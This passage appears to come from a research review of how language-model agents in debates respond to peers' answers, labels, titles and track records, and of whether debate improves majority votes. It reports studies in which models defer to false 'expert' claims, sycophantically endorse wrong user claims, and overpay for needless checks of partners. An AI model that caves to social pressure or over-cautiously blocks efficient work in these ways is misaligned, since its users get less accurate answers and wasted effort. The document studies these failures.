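Past agreement made the agent follow its peers more, whether they were right or wrong. It raised harmful revisions by 14 to 22 percentage points and beneficial ones by only 5. After a history of disagreement, the agent resisted implausible wrong answers better than plausible ones. This difference disappeared after a history of agreement, which suggests that the agent was checking the answers less carefully.

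The effect of disagreement was also weaker than in BenchForm. Peers that had opposed the agent in every earlier round still got it to adopt the right answer two thirds of the time. The two studies used different models, questions and groups, so comparing them doesn't show why. KAIROS can't rule out pattern-following either, because each trust level is also a pattern of agreement between the agent and its peers.

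### When the agent learns who was right

An agent that gets feedback can use it to judge a peer, instead of relying on its own earlier answers. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven recent models such feedback. In each of 324 scenarios, a model works with an imperfect partner over three stages and decides whether to delegate a task, check the partner's work, help or take over. The prompt states how the partner behaves and the cost of each action, so Chu and Huang can calculate the best decision exactly.

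A separate test used 36 pairs of histories. The two histories in each pair have the same earlier actions but differ in the evidence or in the rule for how the evidence arises. The best decision changes in 31 pairs and stays the same in the other five, so a model can't succeed just by reacting to every failure. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly in both halves of all 36 pairs, and the other models did so in 81% to 97% of pairs. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the lowest score runs from 65% to 90%.

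Some of the errors came from too much caution. In one scenario, the best choice was to keep the ordinary contract after a partner succeeded and switch to one that rewards performance after a partner failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. They were right to choose more protection after a failure than after a success, but in both cases they chose more than the partner's record justified. In 32 other scenarios where checking a partner wasn't worth the price, Sonnet paid for a check 29 times and Gemini 26 times.

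These results are good evidence that current models can learn from a partner's record. But the models knew the outcomes and the rules, and they were choosing contracts and checks instead of answers. The models in BenchForm date from 2024 or earlier and had neither feedback nor room to reason. Success in Chu and Huang's scenarios doesn't show whether a current model would still reject a correct answer from six peers who had been wrong in the previous five rounds.

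Developers can also estimate reliability outside the prompt. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes a memory that estimates each adviser's reliability from past answers that someone has checked for correctness. It scores a new answer by adding a term for the adviser's reliability on that kind of question, a term for the answer's content and a constant. The memory also estimates the agent's own reliability, which helps decide whether to consult an adviser. Because the estimates depend on checked answers, agreeing with the agent's mistakes does not raise an adviser's estimated reliability. But the method needs earlier questions with known answers, which agents debating an open question may not have.

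## Does it matter who is said to have given an answer?

A prompt can show an agent its peers' earlier answers and also describe where an answer comes from, using a track record, a title or a label such as "your own answer". If the question and the peer's message are identical each time, any average difference in the agent's response must come from the description.

### A stated record matters more than a title

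Batra and colleagues gave each agent a question, its own earlier argument for one answer and a peer's argument for another. A line in brackets described the peer's status (professor or ordinary person) and track record (strong, poor or unknown). All six descriptions had the same number of tokens, so length can't explain any difference in their effects. A seventh version had no description.

Instead of having the agents write a reply, Batra and colleagues supplied the beginning of one ("My updated answer is") and read off the probability of each option as the next token. From these probabilities they calculated the adoption margin, which is the log-probability of the peer's answer minus that of the agent's own.

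The margin is measured in logits, and a shift of one logit multiplies the odds of the peer's answer against the agent's own by about 2.7. Suppose the agent considers only these two answers and gives each a probability of 50%. A shift of 0.88 multiplies the odds by 2.4 and raises the probability of the peer's answer to 71%. If the agent had given the peer's answer only 5%, the shift would raise it to 11%, so a shift of this size rarely changes the answer of an agent that is already sure.

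The table shows how far each change to the prompt moved the margin. The last two rows come from a separate experiment, described below.

| Change to the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record from poor to strong (ordinary person) | +0.56 | +0.88 | +1.91 |
| Ordinary person to professor (unknown record) | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
| Ordinary person to professor (poor record) | +0.01 | −0.38 | −0.10 |
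| No description to professor with a poor record | −0.20 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Peer's text labelled as the agent's own | +0.75 | +1.09 | +1.30 |
| Same text moved elsewhere in the prompt | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

An agent's record mattered more than its title in all three models, though the title also mattered considerably in Gemma. A title never made up for a poor record, and in Llama a professor with a poor record had less influence than an ordinary person with a poor record.

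Batra and colleagues tested whether the record mattered more only because its wording changed the model's internal state more. They scaled the internal changes caused by the record and the title to the same size, then copied each change from one run into another. The record still had about four times the effect of the title in Qwen and 1.4 times in Gemma. In Llama the ratio was 14, but its 95% interval runs from 7 to 70 because the title had almost no effect. A simple classifier could distinguish professors from ordinary people fairly well using Qwen's internal state, so the model encoded the title but made little use of it.

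It is harder to say whether these shifts were the right size, since "strong" and "poor" aren't percentages. Suppose the agent took them to mean right 80% and 40% of the time. By the Bayesian formula from earlier, changing "poor" to "strong" should then multiply the odds by 6, a shift of 1.79 logits regardless of the number of options. Gemma came close to this, and the other two moved much less. A smaller shift may still be sensible, because these agents had also read the peer's argument, and a record should matter less to a reader who can check the argument.

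### A record stated as a percentage

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Gemma 3 12B had to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt then gave it another language model's answer and stated that model's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. Stating the accuracy allowed an exact comparison with Bayes' rule. The researchers had invented this adviser, so they could choose whether it agreed or disagreed with Gemma.

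An agent choosing between two options should switch if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the agent's confidence in its own answer. Kumaran and colleagues had rescaled the model's probabilities to match its actual accuracy, so its confidence is a fair basis for the comparison. The table gives the confidence below which the model switched more often than not after an adviser disagreed. The prompt didn't show the model its initial answer in these tests.

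| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Should switch below | Did switch below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The adviser in the first row had a stated accuracy of 50%, which the prompt explained was random chance. Its answer was therefore worthless, yet the model usually gave up answers in which it had up to 77% confidence. Advisers with higher stated accuracy persuaded the model more often, but it gave too much weight to disagreement at every level. Over all levels, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, and agreeing advice only 1.1 times as far. Being contradicted seems to have made the model doubt its answer even when the contradiction contained no evidence, much as a request to reconsider does.

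### Experts, friends and other models

A label such as "expert" indicates accuracy only vaguely. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions along with lines such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO". They varied the number of sources and attributed the same answer to experts, friends or other language models. The sources gave no reasons, and their answers were chosen at random, so they were right about half the time.

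With only two options, any wrong answer matches a wrong group's answer, so each model's error rate when answering alone serves as a control. The first column gives the range of that rate across the four models, and the other two give their combined error rate when nine sources were wrong.

| Questions | Wrong alone | Nine other models wrong | Nine experts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (BoolQ) | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
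| Multi-step reasoning (StrategyQA) | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| Moral judgment (ETHICS) | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

Wrong answers caused far more errors when they were attributed to experts than when they were attributed to other models. On reading comprehension, wrong answers attributed to other models raised the agents' error rate by only about 5 percentage points compared with answering alone. Attributing the answers to friends had about the same effect as attributing them to other models.

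For Llama 3.3 70B on reading comprehension, Bajaj and Tiganj could also measure the shift in log-odds towards the wrong answer. The shift was 7.97 with nine experts, 3.70 with nine other models and 2.31 with nine friends. If we treat the nine as independent, Bayes' rule would give these shifts for experts who are right 71% of the time, models that are right 60% of the time and friends who are right 56% of the time. This conversion is rough, but 71% is not an unreasonably high accuracy to assume for people described as experts.

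It would be unfair to call these agents gullible. An agent that is 90% sure of an answer should still give it up if nine independent experts, each right 70% of the time, all say the opposite. By that standard, the agents followed the experts too rarely. They did badly because the label was false, and they could not have known that from the prompt. They may also have had good reason to keep their answers in the reading test, where they could check the passage.

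In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The agents changed their original answers in only 4% to 13% of cases. When the person was an expert, 81% to 95% of the changes were toward the expert's answer, depending on the questions. When the person was a friend, only 28% to 40% were toward the friend's answer, so agents that changed their answers tended to side with the other model.

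The word "expert" influenced the agents in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment much more than "tenured professor" influenced Qwen or Llama in Batra and colleagues' experiment. Bajaj and Tiganj's agents had only the label to go on, whereas the peer in Batra and colleagues' experiment also gave an argument, and its description always mentioned a track record, even if only to call it unknown. The models also differed, and Gemma's response to the title shows that status influences some models more than others.

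### The agent's own answer

In almost every debate, the prompt labels one response as the agent's own. Kumaran and colleagues tested the effect of this label by hiding the agent's initial answer in half of their conditions. Gemma 3 12B changed its initial answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. After opposing advice, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%.

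The model didn't simply copy whatever answer it saw. In a control where it had to say which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced its correct answer with the wrong one, and it changed the visible answer 74.5% of the time. In another test, they told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model of similar size. It then changed its initial answer about equally often whether that answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). So seeing the initial answer made the model more likely to keep it only when the answer was presented as its own.

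An agent's preference for its own answer can make its confidence more accurate. When the model received opposing advice and couldn't see its initial answer, its confidence in that answer was 30 percentage points lower than Bayes' rule implies. When it could see the answer, its confidence was 9 points too high. Its preference for its own answer and its tendency to overreact to disagreement partly cancelled out.

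Batra and colleagues tested the same label by swapping a disagreeing peer's response with the agent's own, so that the peer's text was labelled as the agent's latest opinion and the agent's text as the peer's. The margin moved towards whichever text had the "own" label by 0.75 to 1.30 logits, enough to move an undecided agent to between 68% and 79% in favour of that text. Moving the text within the prompt without relabelling it changed the margin by about 0.03 or less. Because the swap changes two labels at once, some of the effect may come from the agent's real answer losing its "own" label. In Qwen and Llama, the swap still had a larger effect than changing a peer's record from poor to strong.

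These debates use copies of one model, so an agent's initial answer is no more likely to be right than a peer's. A sensible agent would therefore ignore the label "yours" when judging accuracy.

### Identity bias

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, call any such difference in treatment identity bias. An agent can favour a response because it comes from a peer or because it is the agent's own. They model the agent's belief as a set of numbers, one for each option, and the agent picks each option with a probability proportional to its number. When the agent reads a response, the number for the option it supports increases by $w_{\text{own}}$ if the response is the agent's own and by $w_{\text{peer}}$ if it is a peer's.

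When the agent and a single peer disagree, let $\alpha_{\text{own}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{peer}}$ be the agent's belief in its own and the peer's answer before this step, and let $S$ be the sum of all the numbers afterwards. In slightly simplified notation,

$$P(\text{adopt peer's}) = \frac{\alpha_{\text{peer}} + w_{\text{peer}}}{S}, \qquad P(\text{keep own}) = \frac{\alpha_{\text{own}} + w_{\text{own}}}{S}.$$

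Choi and colleagues call the first probability conformity and the second obstinacy, although neither shows why the agent chose as it did. The gap between them is

$$\Delta = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{S}.$$

The first bracket is a difference in belief and the second is identity bias. To separate them, Choi and colleagues run the debate again without labels, so that an agent can't tell its own response from the peer's and has to weight them equally. Subtracting the new gap from the old one leaves the Identity Bias Coefficient,

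$$\text{IBC} = \Delta_{\text{labelled}} - \Delta_{\text{unlabelled}} = \frac{w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}}}{S}.$$

For example, suppose an agent has a belief of 2 in its own answer, 1 in the peer's and 0.5 in each of two others. With labels, its own response adds 1 and the peer's adds 2. Both answers then have 3 out of a total of 7, so the agent is equally likely to keep its answer or switch, and $\Delta$ is 0. Without labels, each response adds 1.5, so the agent has a 50% chance of keeping its answer and a 36% chance of switching, and $\Delta$ is −0.14. The coefficient is therefore 0.14, and its positive sign means that the labels shifted the agent towards the peer's answer, even though $\Delta$ with labels is 0.

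### What happens without labels

Choi and colleagues tested five models on four sets of questions, with five copies of a model in each debate and one peer for each agent. The table gives the results for medical exam questions in the first round of revision, counting only cases where the agent and its peer disagreed.

| Model | Labelled: adopted peer's | Labelled: kept own | Unlabelled: adopted peer's | Unlabelled: kept own | IBC |
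|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.0% | 19.2% | 51.2% | 48.8% | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.9% | 27.4% | 49.8% | 47.1% | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 54.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.8% | 38.2% | 50.9% | 47.3% | 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.4% | 48.6% | 40.8% | 47.5% | −0.02 |

Over all four sets, 18 of the 20 coefficients were positive, so labels usually pushed agents towards their peers. Some of the coefficients are small enough to be noise. Copies of one model that can't tell which response is theirs can't favour it, so the two unlabelled rates should be equal on average, and the difference between Llama's 39% and 55% is presumably due to chance. Across the 20 combinations, the gap between the unlabelled rates is typically about 0.08, which gives an idea of the noise. Nine coefficients, including both negative ones, are within 0.15 of zero and deserve little weight.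 The other eleven are all positive and range from 0.20 to 0.58, which chance can't plausibly explain.

The two prompts also differ in more than the labels. The labelled prompt shows the agent its own latest opinion, then lists "other agents' opinions" and requests an updated response that considers "these agents' opinions". Read literally, this request covers only the peer's opinion. In the unlabelled prompt, the same request covers both responses, which appear in random order. Part of the coefficient may therefore measure how closely the agent follows a request to consider the peer's opinion.

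Removing the labels reduced harmful revisions more than beneficial ones in most cases. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, the rate of harmful revisions fell by 64% and the rate of beneficial ones by 15%. But overall accuracy barely changed, perhaps because disagreements were too rare for the improvement to affect it much.

Choi and colleagues also prove that, in their model, removing labels can't be expected to raise accuracy. Copies of one language model support each option in proportion to their belief in it, so reading one another's responses doesn't change their average belief. But the proof assumes that every response has equal weight, however good its argument, and they list response quality among the things their model leaves out.

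The coefficients rose in the second round. Qwen2.5-7B, the only model tested with four disagreeing peers instead of one, had lower coefficients in that setting. This may be because four responses against one are a reason to switch even without labels, so the labels have less effect.

### Why do the findings point in opposite directions?

Batra and colleagues found that agents gave extra weight to text labelled as their own, while Choi and colleagues found the reverse. Both experiments included Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts can't have differed much, because Batra and colleagues took their debate procedure from another paper by Choi, Zhu and Li.

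One difference between the studies is that Batra and colleagues read the agent's preference before it had written anything, while Choi and colleagues counted answers that followed written reasoning. An agent could favour its own answer at first and then abandon it while writing out its reasoning.

A debate printed by Choi and colleagues fits this explanation. The question was about a seven-month-old who has persistent diarrhoea after an intestinal infection and drinks formula made from cow's milk. A Llama agent had correctly chosen B, a temporary lack of the enzyme that digests lactose. Its peer also argued that lactose was the problem but mistakenly gave the letter A, which stood for fructose intolerance. In its second reply, the agent again concluded that B was correct, but then considered the peer's opinion, wrote that lactose was a strong possibility, and answered A. The only reason it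 gave for switching supported B. An agent given the same two responses without labels kept B.

Kumaran and colleagues' results partly support this explanation, since Gemma 3 12B had to answer at once and favoured its own answer. But OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, also kept its answer more often when that answer was visible. Kumaran and colleagues told models they could change their answer "if you want", whereas the debate prompt asks for an updated response in light of other opinions, so the wording may matter as much as the timing. Testing both wordings with both measurements would show whether it does.

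### When is a label worth following?

A label is useful if it identifies the sources that are more often right, and removing labels discards this information along with the bias. Suppose two peers, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%, disagree on a question with four options. If they err independently, the better peer's answer has an 81% chance of being correct and the other's has a 13% chance. An agent that knows which peer is which can take the better peer's answer. An agent that doesn't know, and can't judge the arguments, has to pick one at random and will be right 47% of the time. If someone has swapped the labels, an agent that trusts them will be right only 13% of the time, which is worse than having no labels.

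Choi and colleagues looked for this drawback in a debate where agents played roles such as a doctor or a general assistant. Removing labels made agents a third less likely to adopt either role's answer. The test couldn't show much, because both roles were right about 80% of the time on their own and the printed debate prompt doesn't include a peer's role. The percentages also suggest very small samples, perhaps as few as 23 disagreements with the doctor and 14 with the assistant.

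A ranking of peers by reliability would keep the useful part of a label. Batra and colleagues cite *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that explicit rankings can redirect influence between agents. Kasprova's group studies sycophancy, which they define as a tendency to agree with a user's incorrect stance, and how it spreads between agents. They measure how often an agent endorses a user's wrong claim, and how often it does so on questions where it privately disagrees. Calculating these rates requires knowing which claims are wrong, so a ranking built on them would have a factual basis. But the ranking would only measure how easily a peer gives in to a user, and a peer that never gives in may be wrong for other reasons.

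An agent usually can't check the label a prompt gives a peer, but whoever writes the prompt can, by counting the peer's right answers on similar questions. Without that check, the label is only an assertion, as is a confidence score that a peer gives its own answer. Even an accurate figure wouldn't guarantee that the agent responds sensibly. Gemma 3 12B often deferred to an adviser that the prompt described as no better than chance.

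## Do peers correct more answers than they spoil?

Peers improve a debate if beneficial revisions outnumber harmful ones. This depends on how readily agents give up right and wrong answers, but also on how many of each they start with. If a share $p$ of the initial answers is correct, and agents spoil a share $h$ of these and correct a share $b$ of the rest, accuracy changes by

$$(1-p)\,b - p\,h.$$

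Suppose 80% of the initial answers are correct, and agents spoil 10% of the correct answers and correct 30% of the wrong ones. The corrections add 6 percentage points to accuracy, and the spoiled answers subtract 8. Agents can therefore be three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one and still become less accurate overall.

### Two studies with opposite results

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, compared how often peers corrected and spoiled the answers of four small open models. Each model first answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions alone. It then read one-line answers from six scripted peers, such as "I go with (B)", with no reasons given, and answered again with its initial answer still in the prompt. All six peers gave the same randomly chosen wrong answer in one condition and the right answer in another. In the baseline condition,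 three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

| Model | Harmful revisions, mixed peers | Harmful revisions, all peers wrong | Beneficial revisions, mixed peers | Beneficial revisions, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
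| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Across all four models, peers who unanimously gave a wrong answer raised the harmful rate by 47.3 percentage points, while peers who unanimously gave the correct answer raised the beneficial rate by only 18.8 points. Qu and colleagues conclude that misleading a model is much easier than correcting it.

Hao and colleagues found the reverse. They took answers that GPT-4o agents had kept when asked to reconsider alone, and counted how often the agents then adopted a peer's answer. After seeing only their peers' answers, the agents spoiled 295 of 1,466 correct answers (20%) and corrected 349 of 1,811 wrong ones (19%). However, 891 of the agents with wrong answers had no peer with the right one. Of the other 920, 38% corrected their answers.

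This comparison still favours beneficial revisions, because agents with correct answers usually had more agreeing peers. Of these agents, 52% shared their answer with three of their four peers, compared with 29% of the 920 agents with wrong answers. Hao and colleagues therefore calculated both rates separately for agents with zero, one, two and three agreeing peers, then averaged them using the same weights for both. This gave a harmful rate of 24.4% and a beneficial rate of 33.1%. When the agents also saw their peers' reasoning, the rates were 32.1% and 40.4%. The 95% intervals for the two gaps run from about 4 to 13 points.

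| Peers who shared the agent's answer | Harmful, answers only | Beneficial, answers only | Harmful, with reasoning | Beneficial, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 60.1% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 47.9% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 34.0% | 24.9% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 18.9% | 6.5% | 14.8% |

### Why the results differ

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. An agent that faces six unanimous opponents has no supporters, and in the first row of the table above, which covers agents without supporters, GPT-4o also spoiled right answers more often than it corrected wrong ones. The 8-point difference with answers only could be chance, since the row contains just 98 correct and 178 wrong answers, but the 20-point difference with reasoning is less likely to be. The row doesn't quite match Qu and colleagues' unanimous groups, though. It includes agents with wrong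 answers if at least one peer is right, so their other peers may be pulling them towards different wrong answers. The remaining rows, which carry 88% of the weight in the average, describe agents with at least one supporter.

Qu and colleagues' baseline also exaggerates the asymmetry. In the mixed group, the right answer has three of the six votes and no other answer has more than one. This lead encourages agents with the right answer to keep it and agents with a wrong answer to switch to it, so the harmful rate starts low and the beneficial rate starts high. The problem is clearest with Qwen, which followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were right (98.2%) or wrong (95.5%). Measured from the baseline, however, its harmful rate rose by 91 points and its beneficial rate by only 43.

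In another of Qu and colleagues' conditions, which offers a more neutral baseline, all six peers said they were unsure, and Qwen changed only 7.4% of its answers. Its overall revision rates imply that it first got a little over half the questions right. Even if all of the 7.4% had been changes of one kind, unanimous peers would raise both rates by at least 80 points from this baseline, so the asymmetry practically disappears for Qwen.

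In the other three models, some of the gap remains. Their harmful rate with unanimous wrong peers was 13 to 21 points higher than their beneficial rate with unanimous correct ones. Part of the reason is that any change spoils a correct answer, but only a change to one particular option corrects a wrong one. With four options, an agent that switched at random would spoil a right answer every time and correct a wrong one only a third of the time. Llama and Mistral were unstable enough for this to matter, since each changed 44% of its answers when all six peers were unsure. Even when all six peers gave the right answer, the four models together changed 20% of their wrong answers to a different wrong answer.

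The questions differ too. Qu and colleagues point out that a model can improve its answer only on a question it first got wrong, and these questions are probably harder. A peer's bare answer may make a model doubt itself, but it doesn't help the model solve the problem.

We can partly allow for difficulty by looking only at questions the models first got wrong. On these, when six peers agreed on an answer, the models switched to it in 57% of cases if it was wrong and 53% if it was right. The first figure slightly understates the peers' influence, because their wrong answer was sometimes the one the model had already given. Still, the two rates are similar, so the models' choices seem to have depended mostly on how many peers gave an answer.

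GPT-4o is a stronger model, and its peers were real copies of itself. On a question it usually gets right, an agent with a wrong answer tends to have correct peers and may return to the right answer by itself. Hao and colleagues' single reflection call removes only some of these cases. They also excluded agents that changed their answers on their own, while Qu and colleagues kept them.

Hao and colleagues repeated their experiment with two other models and on other question sets, and counted at least as many beneficial as harmful adoptions in all eight combinations of model and question set. Several counts were nearly tied, such as 40 to 39 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on MMLU-Pro, and the 95% interval excluded an even split only in the main experiment. It is therefore reasonably well established that beneficial adoptions outnumber harmful ones for GPT-4o on one set of questions, but this is unproven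 elsewhere.

### A title helps right and wrong answers alike

Qu and colleagues also gave one peer a title, such as "team leader" or "research director". In mixed groups, this raised the harmful rate from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered the beneficial rate from 32.7% to 30.4%. In unanimous groups, it raised the harmful rate by 2.1 points and the beneficial rate by 2.5 points. These effects are small compared with those of unanimity. Similarly, in Batra and colleagues' experiments, a professor's title had less effect than a stated track record.

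In a further test, one to five of the six peers had titles. Those with titles all gave one answer, and the rest all gave the opposing one. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, the share of models that switched to their answer rose by about 30 points when that answer was right and 28 when it was wrong. Qu and colleagues take this as evidence that titles sway models regardless of correctness. But each added title also moved a vote to the titled side, which grew from a minority of one to a majority of five. The models may have responded only to the number of votes. Comparing five peers with titles to five without, with one peer disagreeing in both cases, would isolate the effect of the titles.

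### How many correct peers does a wrong agent need?

To measure the effect of correct peers directly, Hao and colleagues took 250 questions on which a GPT-4o agent had given a wrong answer and kept it after reflection. They wrote the answers of its four peers themselves, without reasons, and varied how many were right.

| Correct peers | Final answers correct |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
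| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

In the first two conditions, three peers agreed on the same wrong answer. The fourth peer gave a different wrong answer in one condition and the right answer in the other, so the 8.4-point difference between them measures the effect of one correct peer against an unchanged majority. Adding a second correct peer produced a much larger rise, to 61.2%, but it also broke up the wrong majority.

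The third row contains a small sign of re-evaluation. Hao and colleagues call this group balanced, which suggests that the two wrong peers also agreed with each other. An agent that only counted votes would then have chosen the right answer at most half the time, but GPT-4o chose it 61.2% of the time. It could apparently sometimes recognise the right answer once an agent had suggested it. This ability was weak compared with the effect of a majority, since GPT-4o chose the right answer only 14% of the time when three peers opposed it.

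Agents that are wrong also rarely face a correct majority. Among GPT-4o's stable wrong answers in the real debates, 49% had no correct peer and only 11% faced a correct majority, which is unsurprising because the agents were copies of one model.

### When the agents differ in ability

Different models may have different weaknesses, so an agent in a mixed group could more often have a peer with the correct answer. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, listed here from most to least able. The agents used the standard update request and revised their answers twice. Wynn and colleagues compared the majority vote before and after the debate on five samples of 100 questions from each of three tasks: CommonsenseQA, MMLU (an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro) and GSM8K (school maths problems).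 The table gives the results for five of their ten groups.

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
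| Three Mistral | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |

Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and task, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. Wynn and colleagues stress that this happened even when stronger models were in the majority. The best evidence is the group of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent, which lost 7 to 8 points on every task. With two GPT agents and one Mistral agent, the losses of 0.4 to 2.2 points are too small to distinguish from chance. Three identical Mistral agents also lost 9 points on MMLU, so debate can lower accuracy even without a weaker member.

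Some groups did better after the debate. A group of one GPT agent and two Llama agents gained 3 points on MMLU and 4.4 on GSM8K, so a stronger minority can sometimes persuade a weaker majority. Groups gained more often on GSM8K than on CommonsenseQA, which may be because a maths solution is fairly easy to check.

Wynn and colleagues also found more harmful than beneficial revisions over the debates as a whole. Groups that start with mostly right answers have more answers to spoil than to correct, so this doesn't show that the agents were easier to mislead than to correct. The experiment also had no control without peers, so we can't tell how many of these answers would have changed anyway. In Batra and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B became less accurate when it revised its answers alone, so repeated requests to update may partly explain its loss of accuracy in Wynn and colleagues'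 groups.

A prompt that emphasised correctness did not significantly reduce harmful revisions, and in many cases they became more frequent. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would receive a payoff of 1 for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and that their goal was to maximise the total. The new prompt also stopped describing the peers' reasoning as advice, so it may have changed more than the agents' motive. A payoff for being right also gives the agents no information about whether their peers are reliable. An agent that believes the majority is probably right should follow it to earn the payoff.

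### Better individual answers, same vote

Even when peers correct more answers than they spoil, the group's decision may not improve. On the disputed questions in Hao and colleagues' main experiment, 36.9% of the individual answers were right at first, 42.2% after reflection alone and 45.9% after the agents read their peers' reasoning. Peers therefore added 3.7 points over reflection alone, but the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was identical.

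| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote over five initial answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reflection, then vote | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Peers' answers only, then vote | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning, then vote | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Compared with reflection, the full debate corrected the group's answer on 107 questions and spoiled it on another 107. It also used 57% more tokens. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −0.59 to +0.59 points, so a large benefit from peers is unlikely in this setting, though a small one is possible.

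An agent's correction changes the result of a majority vote only if it changes which answer has the majority. Suppose three of five agents are right and the other two adopt their answer. Individual accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, but the majority answer was already right.

Copying of this kind could account for much of the individual improvement. The initial vote was right on about 54 more questions than the average single agent. That difference must come from disputed questions, since the vote matches every agent's answer when they all agree. If every agent had adopted the initial majority's answer without evaluating any arguments, individual accuracy on the disputed questions would have risen from 37% to about 42%, which the vote had already reached.

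### More agreement, including on wrong answers

Batra and colleagues compared the same three votes in their groups of three copies, one over the initial answers, one after three rounds of debate and one after three rounds of reflection. Debate beat the initial vote by 1.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B (88.0% to 89.2%), 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.2 for Gemma-4-E4B. The interval for Llama includes zero. These figures cover only the questions where every agent's initial and final answers were readable. If unreadable answers are counted as wrong, the gain rises to about 3 points, but only because agents most often failed to give a readable answer in the initial round.

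The average change is small, but some kinds of question showed larger gains or losses. Debate raised Llama's accuracy on safety questions from 73.9% to 78.1% but lowered it on knowledge questions from 75.7% to 71.6%. Almost all of Qwen's improvement came from questions on maths and academic subjects.

Debate had a more consistent effect on unanimous wrong answers. They made up 9.8% of Qwen's results after debate and 6.6% after reflection. For Llama the shares were 19.2% and 11.8%, and for Gemma the share was 3.6 points higher after debate. This matters to anyone who uses agreement as a sign that an answer is safe to accept, because there is no dissenting vote to warn them, as there is when a wrong answer wins by two votes to one.

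Most of these errors were present from the start. When the initial majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups ended the debate unanimously behind the same wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% and 43%, respectively, after reflection. More generally, when a group began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. In Qwen and Gemma, this share was about the same whether the final answer was right or wrong. So debate mostly led the lone dissenter to adopt the majority's answer, which helped only when the majority was right to begin with.

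### How many independent voters are left?

A majority vote can be more accurate than its individual voters because they make different mistakes. Three independent agents that are each right 60% of the time have a 64.8% chance of producing a correct majority (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). This is the simplest case of Condorcet's jury theorem. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) points out that the theorem requires the voters' errors to be independent. If all three agents always fail together, the vote is right 60% of the time, the same as a single agent.

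Batra and colleagues express this loss as an effective number of voters. They score each agent 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and estimate the correlation $r$ between the scores of agents answering the same question. If each score has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ equally correlated scores has variance $\sigma^2\,(1 + (n-1)r)/n$. The average of $m$ independent scores has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives

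$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{3}{1+2r} \text{ for three agents}.$$

With no correlation, three agents count as three voters. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as 3 / (1 + 1) = 1.5 voters, and with a correlation of 1, they count as one. Suppose, for example, that the three agents above copy a single answer half the time and answer independently otherwise. Their correlation is then 0.5, and the vote is right 62.4% of the time, which is half the advantage over a single agent that three independent agents would have.

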